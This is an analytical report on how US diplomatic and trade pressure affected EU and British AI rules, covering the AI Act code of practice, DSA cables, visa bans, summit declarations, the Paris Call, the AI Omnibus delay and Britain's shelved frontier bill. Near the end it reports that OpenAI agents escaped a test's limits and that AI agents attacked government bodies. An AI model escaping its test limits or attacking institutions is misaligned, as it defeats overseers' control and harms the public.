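Embassies usually work more quietly. In spring 2025, independent experts were drafting a code of practice for the Commission that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code can show compliance more simply. In late April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments, urging them not to adopt the code as drafted. American companies were making the same complaint, that the draft went beyond the law and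 added new burdens.

Unlike most American complaints of the period, this is a specific request about an AI rule. The Commission missed its 2 May deadline, saying that participants had asked for more time, and published the code on 10 July. The final version kept a chapter on safety and security, under which developers of the most powerful models must assess severe risks and generally bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

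The letter may have contributed to a ten-week delay and some softer wording, but it did not stop the code, and the general-purpose model rules took effect on time in August 2025. The softer wording is hard to attribute to diplomats, because companies had been commenting on drafts since the previous autumn and the drafters had already loosened several provisions by March.

### Rubio's instructions to diplomats

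On 4 August 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American embassies in Europe a cable, which Reuters obtained, telling them to build support for repealing or amending the DSA. It gave diplomats particular changes to ask for:

- a narrower definition of illegal content
- lower fines, or none
- the removal or revision of the EU's code of conduct on disinformation
- less reliance on "trusted flaggers", the organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must treat as a priority

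Diplomats were to raise these points regularly with governments and with the authorities that enforce the law. Lobbying in national capitals makes some sense, because the member states would have to approve any amendment. It also bypasses the Commission, which has the strongest interest in defending its own law. But only the Commission can propose an amendment, so a sympathetic minister in Budapest or Rome could do little more than ask for one.

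None of the four changes has happened, and in December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the law, on X.

In February 2026, Reuters reported that Rubio had sent a second cable, telling diplomats to oppose "data sovereignty" laws that would restrict how American companies handle foreigners' data. In this one he mentioned AI directly, warning that such laws could limit AI and cloud services. Four months later, Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) reported that the EU was doing the opposite of what Rubio wanted. The article appeared on 25 June, the day the EU joined Pax Silica and its member states approved the Turnberry deal. Brussels evidently thought it could cooperate with Washington on trade and supply chains without obeying it on cloud regulation.

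### Visa bans

In May 2025 Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans. On 23 December, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department applied the policy to five Europeans. The best known is Thierry Breton, a French former commissioner who helped create the DSA and sent Elon Musk the letter that Vance described as a threat to arrest Musk. The other four run organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford are British, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon lead the German group HateAid.

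Unlike a tariff, a visa ban targets an individual. The Commission might accept small trade losses to defend a law, but an official who has family in the United States, or hopes to work there, bears the effects of a ban alone. Washington also loses almost nothing by imposing one. But Breton had left office in September 2024, so banning him could not change any of his decisions. If the ban had a practical purpose, it was to warn his successors.

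Groups outside government are probably more vulnerable. HateAid is a trusted flagger in Germany, and an organisation that holds American grants or whose staff often travel to the United States might decide not to apply for that role. Ahmed was more exposed than most people who enforce European digital law because he lived in the United States and faced deportation as well as a travel ban. A federal judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

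The Commission condemned the bans and said it could respond quickly if necessary. Macron called them intimidation. La Lettre's *L'eurodéputé Christophe Grudler pointe l'immobilisme de von der Leyen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, wrote to von der Leyen asking her to get the sanctions on Breton and the others lifted quickly. By then the bans had lasted more than eight months, and the EU had not retaliated.

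The bans do not seem to have deterred the Commission from enforcing the law. In January 2026, about a month after the announcement, it opened a DSA investigation into Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform, over sexualised images of real people. This is a fairly demanding test because the case concerns AI and an ally of Trump's, and it opened soon after the bans. It cannot show whether junior officials have become more cautious in cases that never became public.

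### How a refusal to sign works

Summit declarations are political promises that no court enforces. A US refusal to sign still matters because most frontier labs are American. Without the US signature, no government with direct authority over those labs has promised anything. Other signatories can regulate the labs' sales in their own markets, as the EU does, but they cannot inspect a lab in San Francisco.

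A host that expects the US to refuse to sign a declaration has a reason to weaken the text beforehand. As an invented example, suppose a strong declaration would be worth 10 points if it covered every frontier developer, but only a fifth of frontier development takes place in countries willing to sign. Its value is then 10 × 0.2 = 2. A weaker declaration worth 3 points might attract Washington and cover 90 per cent of development, for a value of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so the host would do better to weaken the text. The threat of a US refusal can therefore change a declaration even if American negotiators propose no wording.

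Companies can change this calculation by signing for themselves. If American labs responsible for another 40 per cent of development accept the strong text, and the host considers a company's promise half as reliable as a government's, the strong text is worth 10 × (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 4. That is more than the weak text is worth, even though the US government has not signed.

### The summit texts compared

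| Text | What signatories undertook | Who signed | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | To identify shared risks from frontier AI, cooperate on research and keep meeting | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | To prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
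| Paris, February 2025 | To pursue broad priorities such as access, sustainability and trustworthy AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To widen access to AI and share tools and good practice, all voluntarily | 88 countries and organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | To build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, report incidents and provide shutdown mechanisms | Six to nine countries and about ten companies | No | On a later list | No |

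At Seoul, 16 companies also promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. This pledge went further than anything governments promised. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Zhipu.

How demanding a text is does not fully explain whether the United States signs it. Under Biden, it signed the Seoul statement, the only one of the first four to point towards specific risk thresholds. Under Trump, it refused to sign a Paris text that asked almost nothing of developers. The new administration probably objected more to words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable", and to support for a larger United Nations role, than to any burden on American companies. In New Delhi, it signed a text centred on access and voluntary cooperation, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that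 the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

The New Delhi text looks diluted, because it mentions safety mostly in general terms and brought back both the US and the UK as signatories. But India had its own reasons for such a text. It wanted poorer countries to have cheap access to computing and models, and many of those countries see rules on frontier risks as a concern of rich countries. Without earlier drafts to compare, it is impossible to tell how much the hosts gave up for the American signature. Since 2023, hosts have also needed wording that China would accept.

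### The Paris Call

By the autumn of 2026, Washington was vetting frontier models and had largely dropped its objection to safety testing, but it still objected to international commitments. On 9 November Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and proposed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

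The signatories' promises were much more specific than those in the Paris text of February 2025. Policymakers, researchers and developers are to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The call also covers alerts about serious incidents and the danger that humans lose control of a system, which the Paris text left out.

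Some of the wording gives developers ample room to avoid commitments. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For an American lab, the main national authority is the US government, which has signed nothing. The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

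Official lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. According to Canada's page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, so the three countries may have joined later. Britain's account of the meeting, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes Andy Burnham's remarks but does not mention a signature. Germany, South Korea, Australia and the EU itself appear on neither list.

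The wording grew slightly stronger. Canada's version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. A host worried about losing US support would have been more likely to remove verification than to add it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed in Paris, so a US refusal to sign does not bind American developers. In September 2026, Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* reported a "morally binding" agreement among leading companies, which gave Washington its own voluntary alternative. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft accepted ten principles that came out of a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. Google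 had not signed in Paris, which suggests that companies choose among such texts according to what each one requires.

### Whether diplomatic pressure alone has changed a rule

No allied AI rule in force seems to have changed because of diplomatic pressure alone. Washington made its most specific requests about the code of practice and the DSA. The code came out late, and the DSA did not change. The withdrawal of the liability directive was a retreat, but no one has shown that the US asked for it. Britain's unpassed frontier bill may be an exception, because ministers can drop a bill without a vote or a public explanation.

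US diplomacy after February 2025 also rarely came without trade pressure. Rubio's August cable arrived a week after the Turnberry deal and three weeks before Trump threatened tariffs over the laws it targeted. A European minister who heard an ambassador's complaint that month would have thought about cars and steel whether or not the ambassador mentioned them. The minister then knew which rule the US wanted changed and had tariffs as a reason to change it. Embassy requests also let a government concede in private, which does it less political harm at home.

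Public methods can have the opposite effect. After the visa bans, any European politician who proposed weakening the DSA risked appearing to abandon five people whom a foreign government had punished for supporting the law. In the terms of the inequality, the bans raised D, the political damage from yielding, while adding little to p × C, so they may have made Washington's request harder to grant.

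Refusals to sign have had more effect on international texts than on national laws. The next test will come in 2027, when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Burnham told Macron that AI would be at the top of its agenda. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States can usually block wording it opposes. In November 2025, however, the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit, which gives Burnham a precedent if he prefers a stronger text without an American signature.

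## The delay of the EU AI Act

American diplomats complained about European digital rules throughout 2025, apparently without changing any AI rule in force. The AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, then postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, a large part of the law, by 12 to 16 months. Europe's own preparations were badly behind, which explains more of the delay than anything Washington did, though several news reports attributed it partly to American pressure. The Omnibus left the rules for frontier models in place.

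### Why the high-risk rules were not ready

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk in two situations. A stand-alone system is high-risk if people use it in a listed field, such as hiring, credit, education or policing. AI inside a product is high-risk if it performs a safety function and the product, such as a medical device, already needs an independent safety check.

The Act states the duties in general terms, such as using suitable data, allowing for human oversight and reaching an appropriate level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these phrases into technical specifications, called harmonised standards. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Without these standards, the developer of a CV-screening tool has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and defend its answer to a regulator.

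By 2025 the standards were late, and governments were late in appointing national authorities and approving the bodies that check products. In November 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the standards needed to be ready a year before the rules started, according to *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (Kroet, 2025). For rules starting in August 2026, that date had already passed.

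### From "no pause" to a proposal

In February 2025, the Commission promised to simplify digital laws by the end of the year. By March, some lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act feared that the Commission would weaken it to satisfy American companies and the Trump administration, as Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune.

In early June, ministers first formally discussed pausing the AI Act's deadlines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, reports that Czechia proposed a two-year delay, Germany was open to an extension, and Spain warned against using simplification to deregulate. Virkkunen did not rule out postponing parts of the law if the standards were missing.

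A month later the Commission seemed to rule out a delay. Responding to companies and several member states that wanted a pause, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock" (Reuters, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). Virkkunen still opposed a delay on 23 September, although the Commission was by then considering one (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November.

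The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The stand-alone rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and the product rules 12 months after, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Council, which represents the member states, and Parliament preferred certainty, so they made those deadlines the fixed start dates. Under the Commission's plan, the stand-alone rules would have started in August 2027 if it had confirmed on 2 February that the standards were ready. They will now start that December, even if the standards arrive early.

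The delay had to take effect before the original start date of 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act delays could be separated out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission considered a separate bill containing only the delay, in case the wider package stalled. Parliament's two lead committees backed their version in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (SCL, 2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree in April and reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it came into force six days before the original start date.

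### What the law changed

The main dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the original Act:

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
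| Ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose model rules | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the general-purpose model rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission had not proposed the new ban, but the Council and the parliamentary committees both called for one in March 2026, two months after the Commission opened its case against Grok over sexualised images. The ban covers systems designed to make such material and systems that foreseeably produce it because the developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place. It was an odd addition to a law meant to please Washington, since several of the best-known image generators are American.

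Other amendments loosened the Act. Companies must take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it. Machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the loosening the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register systems that are in a field the Act lists as high-risk but that the company judges not to be high-risk. The final law keeps the requirement but shortens the registration.

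The Omnibus also gave more power to the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, it alone now supervises AI products that companies build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies' offices, order access to their systems, and impose fines. Most of these companies are American. They may still welcome dealing with one regulator instead of 27, and the US government now has a single office to lobby about them.

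### The evidence that Washington caused it

On 7 November 2025, twelve days before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission planned to pause parts of the Act amid intense pressure from large technology companies and the US government. The article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. It added that officials were wary of provoking retaliation from the White House and had accepted a trade deal that summer partly because they feared for Ukraine.

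This is the best evidence of American influence on the delay, because it indicates that the two governments discussed the AI Act itself. But "engaging" could mean that American officials asked for a delay, that the EU offered one, or that the EU only told them what it was planning. The official was anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*, 2025). No one has published an American request to postpone the high-risk rules.

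The order of events also raises the suspicion that the Commission agreed to the delay as part of the Turnberry deal with the US. It refused a pause in early July, accepted the lopsided deal at the end of July, and proposed the delay in November. But the responsible commissioner was still arguing against a delay eight weeks after the deal, which would be strange if the Commission had already agreed to one.

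ECFR argues that the Commission, by presenting the package as a cure for Europe's lack of innovation, accepted the American claim that Europe lags because it regulates too much. When European officials showed Lutnick the package on 24 November, he dismissed it and made his steel offer instead. ECFR concludes that the Trump administration treats a concession as an invitation to demand more.

In the earlier inequality, this means that yielding does little to lower q, the chance of a penalty afterwards. Lutnick's response fits that view, but Trump had been attacking the DMA and the DSA for months, and Lutnick might have made the same demand without the omnibus. The argument also doesn't show why the Commission acted. It may have hoped to placate Washington, in which case it failed, but it may mainly have wanted to help European companies.

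### The Draghi report and the drive to cut red tape

Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness was published in September 2024, two months before Trump won the presidential election. It argued that layers of regulation raise costs and make it harder for companies to enter markets. Ursula von der Leyen then set a target of cutting administrative burdens by 25 per cent, and by 35 per cent for small and medium-sized companies. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) calls the digital package the seventh omnibus in this programme. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act.

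The EU's similar cuts to laws in many fields suggest a general cause, but they do not rule out US pressure, because Washington had also objected to some of those laws. IENE's *EU to Delay 'High Risk' AI Rules Until 2027* (2025) reports that the EU had already weakened environmental laws after complaints from business and the US government.

The Commission attributed the delay itself to narrower causes: missing standards and guidance, and the late appointment of national authorities. It gave these reasons in its explanatory memorandum, a copy of which is in a file from Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei, *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett*, 2025), and the final law repeats them. The memorandum also describes three consultations in spring 2025 that drew 718 responses in total, and a call for evidence that autumn that drew 513.

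*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that several business groups wanted a new timetable for the AI Act, while campaign groups and individual citizens saw no need for one. Smaller companies asked for guidance and support tools more than for legal changes.

The Commission was partly to blame for the late guidelines and standards. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* shows that the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still unpublished in May 2026, three months before the original start date. The Act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are missing. The Commission could have started on the guidelines and specifications earlier if it had been determined to keep to August 2026.

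Part of the package came from the drive to cut red tape, not from missing standards. The Commission proposed to drop companies' duty to train their staff, although they did not need a technical standard to do so. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimates that ending this duty would save businesses €223 million a year, more than the €68 million to €204 million from the new high-risk timetable.

### Letters from companies, and pressure from Berlin and Paris

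The best-known appeal for delay came from European industry. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the French AI lab Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before the Act's main duties took effect. No US official is known to have made such a direct request about the high-risk rules.

Germany's position had been visible since the ministers' meeting in June. On 23 October the leaders of all the member states jointly called for ambitious simplification packages, including one on digital rules. In November, shortly before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany both supported simplification at a summit in Berlin, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. The Commission had already drafted its proposal by then, so the summit is better evidence of what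 the two governments wanted than of what influenced the Commission.

The change for machinery may be the clearest sign of pressure from business. The Commission had not proposed it. On 12 March 2026, business organisations wrote to Parliament and the Council, asking them to regulate AI through existing product laws in sectors that already had them. Parliament and the Council did so for machinery, an industry in which Germany is exceptionally strong. The US government had no obvious reason to ask for this change.

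These companies and governments wanted the delay for their own reasons. In the earlier inequality, the Commission placed a low value, V, on the original date because it thought that starting on time would cost European businesses money and achieve little without standards. Many member states would have welcomed a delay, so D, the political damage from yielding, may have been negative. If so, the Commission could have postponed the rules without any threat.

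### Lobbying by American companies

American technology companies have offices and trade associations in Brussels and would lobby there whoever was president. Their influence on the AI Act is therefore separate from the US government's, even when the government repeats their arguments.

Meta protested most publicly, refusing in July 2025 to sign the code of practice that American diplomats had also criticised. It said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and warned that Europe's approach risked cutting the continent off from the most advanced AI services. Meta still had to follow the law, and the rules behind the code took effect on schedule in August. The Omnibus did not change them.

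The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association represents companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Niestadt reports that it asked for fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law contains both. But the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates, and the Council also wanted them fixed. The association's request on marking AI-generated content was more distinctive. It wanted companies to have twelve months, and they got four. European telecoms companies asked for a longer delay to the high-risk rules than the association did.

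Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl traced much of the wider digital package to requests from large technology companies. Comparing the package with those requests can show that lobbyists and officials wanted the same thing, but not that one persuaded the other. Some American companies sell software for hiring and education, so they have a stake in the high-risk rules, but so do their European competitors. When Siemens and Google ask for the same delay, it is impossible to tell from the resulting law which of them the Commission listened to.

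### What Washington asked for and what changed

Washington's main demands and the EU's changes line up poorly:

| Rules | Known American pressure | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DMA | Public demand to soften it in return for lower steel tariffs | No amendment; fines continued |
| DSA | Specific changes listed in a State Department cable; visa bans | No amendment; first fine imposed |
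| General-purpose model rules | Letter against the draft code of practice | Code ten weeks late; rules on time |
| High-risk rules | One report of talks about "adjustments" to the AI Act | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |

This pattern is evidence against simple coercion. If American threats had determined which rules the EU loosened, it would probably have loosened the DMA first, because Trump tied tariffs to it and Google wanted relief from it. Instead, the EU postponed the rules that European banks, hospitals and manufacturers would have had to follow. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) describes complaints about the Act from industries as different as banking and energy.

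Washington may still have had an effect despite the mismatch. The Commission may have offered the high-risk rules as a smaller concession, hoping to protect the DMA. Lutnick's dismissal of the package on 24 November also fits that explanation, since a real offer can be rejected. American hostility may also have made a retreat easier to propose, even if no one in Washington chose which rule to change.

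### Timing, testimony and shared causes

The process began before Trump's return. Draghi's report dates from 2024, and the standards would have been late under any American president. The crucial change came between 23 September 2025, when Virkkunen opposed a delay, and 7 November, when a draft contained one. In those weeks the call for evidence closed and EU leaders demanded simplification, while Washington was still threatening a trade investigation over a fine on Google. The European events were more directly connected to the AI Act than the American ones.

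Parliament approved the Omnibus two weeks after Trump signed his order on vetting frontier models. This timing is only weak evidence that the EU was not simply following Washington, because the order had nothing to do with the hiring software and medical devices covered by the high-risk rules. The EU could follow the US on frontier models and still postpone those rules.

The Commission repeatedly denied giving in to external pressure, Kroet reports. When a journalist asked Regnier about American pressure on 7 November, he said the Commission was hearing concerns from industry and member states, and that a third country should not decide EU rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). The Commission would have said this whether or not it was true. The unnamed official's remark about "engaging" is more credible because it embarrassed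 the Commission, but it is also much vaguer. The best support for the denial is that others in Europe sought a delay, including Czechia in June and Siemens in July.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the delay, which would have had to compare it with other options, because it considered the amendments technical. Critics disputed that the amendments were technical. Without an assessment, outsiders have the Commission's stated reasons but no detailed account of the alternatives it rejected.

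Several causes of the delay were present in both Europe and the United States. Politicians in both places feared falling behind in AI, and the same companies lobbied in Brussels and Washington. But these pressures did not delay AI laws everywhere, since South Korea's took effect on schedule in January 2026.

American pressure was probably not necessary for the delay, and by itself would not have been enough, but it may have made the Commission move sooner. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, the standards would still have been missing in August 2026 and European companies would still have wanted more time, so some delay to the high-risk rules seems likely. If Trump had won but the standards had been ready, the Commission would have struggled to justify a delay, and most of Parliament would probably have seen it as surrender to the US.

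### What the delay means for safety

The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the danger that frontier models could help someone build a weapon, carry out major cyberattacks or escape human control. The rules single out models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

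Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the obligations for general-purpose models. The duty to mark AI-generated content is the only duty for "general-purpose systems" that the final law delays, although ECFR's commentary said the proposal would slow these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the original Act provided.

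In a small change to the rules on codes of practice, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. That power might have put some pressure on companies that refused to sign, such as Meta. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, and signatories can still rely on one that is.

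The delay matters more for everyday harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical device, and some systems will stay exempt well beyond 2027. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems that were on the market before the start date, unless the developer significantly changes the design. A company that sells its first copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can still sell the same design to other employers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to meet them from the first sale. The postponement therefore exempts another 16 months' worth of products and gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. However, systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, and many developers update their software so often that they will lose the exemption quickly.

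The two sets of rules overlap somewhat. AI that performs safety functions in power or water networks counts as high-risk, so its developers now have until December 2027 to comply. A failure there could harm many people at once. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may also need more attention than the Act gives them. In June 2026, Virkkunen said the Act did not need an update for agents, despite warnings about cybersecurity and misuse, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

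For frontier models, much now depends on how the AI Office uses its powers. The Commission estimated that the office's extra work under the Omnibus would need 53 full-time staff. The law requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount. As with the DMA, lenient enforcement would be an easier way to accommodate Washington than another change to the law. Parliament and the member states may also get another chance to amend the rules, because the Commission is reviewing all EU digital law in a "fitness check", for which the public consultation closed in March 2026.

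## Britain's shelved frontier AI bill

British ministers shelved their planned law on frontier models without a vote because they never introduced it, whereas the EU needed seven months and votes in two institutions to postpone its high-risk rules. In 2025 Labour insiders named Trump as a reason for delaying the British bill, and in December 2026 a cabinet minister said on television that a law could cause Britain to lose access to frontier models.

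### What the bill would have done

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the party won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, promised only to seek suitable legislation. In the week of Trump's election that November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate in 2025. He wanted to turn the labs' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and to give the institute now called AISI more independence from ministers.

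The short bill that ministers planned would have required developers of the largest models to hand them over to the institute for testing. It would have left hiring software, medical devices and most other uses to existing regulators. Ministers never published a draft, so it is unclear whether a bad test result could have stopped a release.

AISI needed a law because it cannot compel companies to give it access to their models. Leading labs had agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 that governments should test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given AISI access before release. Access improved later that year, and AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists, but cooperation is still voluntary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action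 when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

### How the bill slipped

In late February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, which they had hoped to publish before Christmas, until at least the summer. Its Labour sources said ministers did this because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. One source said there were still no firm proposals for what the law would contain.

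Ten days earlier Kyle had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. American conservatives complained most about those two subjects, so excluding them removed a likely source of friction. The institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities, which was already its main work, so it lost little.

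In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety. Musicians, publishers and film-makers were fighting AI companies over the use of their work in training, and the House of Lords had just held up another bill for months over the same issue. Combining the two subjects meant that the copyright dispute could delay the testing of frontier models. The dispute was domestic, though American labs had a large stake in the outcome.

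The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to AISI's work and to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Competition for investment

The Guardian's sources gave two reasons, which point to different mechanisms. Aligning with Trump for fear of his reaction would be a response to expected coercion, while trying to keep AI companies interested is a way to compete for investment.

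Competition was affecting British policy before Trump took office. In January 2025, a week before his inauguration, the government published an AI plan by the technology investor Matt Clifford. He called Britain's light approach to AI regulation an advantage over stricter countries and advised ministers to preserve it. Trump had already won the election, so the date does not rule out his influence, but the government badly wanted economic growth and had reason to welcome the advice without him.

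The bill gave companies little reason to invest elsewhere. A duty to submit models sold in Britain applies to the product, so OpenAI could not escape it by moving its London staff to Dublin. A company that only builds data centres would not face the duty, and would care more about electricity and planning permission. Ministers probably worried about how a law would look to executives deciding where to announce their next project. Seven months after the reported delay, American companies pledged investments alongside the Tech Prosperity Deal. Some have since dropped those pledges, even though Britain still has no frontier AI law.

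### Washington starts testing

By June 2026 the US government wanted early access to frontier models. If Britain had shelved its bill mainly to stay aligned with US policy, this was a good time to revive it.

Britain tightened its policy in the following months. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. US Commerce Department officials had imposed similar restrictions on Anthropic in June. Later in September, a government spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume" existing rules would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences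 against growing AI risks*, 2026).

But Britain had its own reasons to tighten AI policy. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, and the Commons science committee, chaired by the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan about it in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) also mentions reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of catastrophe. The country also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Ministers cited such incidents, not Trump's order, to justify their plans. A common cause therefore explains the tightening at least as well as imitation of Washington does.

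Britain could have followed Washington without passing a testing law, because Trump's order set up a voluntary framework and Britain's own voluntary testing dated from 2023. The United States can back up its requests with export controls because the labs are American, but Britain has no comparable power over the labs.

Narayan also gave a domestic reason for not legislating. According to Breese, he argued that Britain had in effect already banned "superintelligence" (AI that far surpasses people), because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes training a frontier model there illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law, since a developer that copies works without a licence risks being sued but usually commits no crime. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on building such systems in Britain would not affect models that American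 labs build in the United States and sell to British customers.

### The White House asks to go first

The US turn to testing soon created a problem for AISI that deregulation had not. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". The companies did not object. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), cites a Politico report that Anthropic then limited AISI's access to its new model, Mythos 5.1.

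The White House request may not have been the only reason Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was its second refusal in a month. If the first came before the request, Anthropic had reasons of its own.

The White House withdrew its request within about two and a half weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relies on the Telegraph, reports that American developers can again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration. The next day, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with the labs and the US government "to retain access" for AISI, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models AISI was testing (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By early December AISI had also published results on two OpenAI models,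 though that does not show when it received them.

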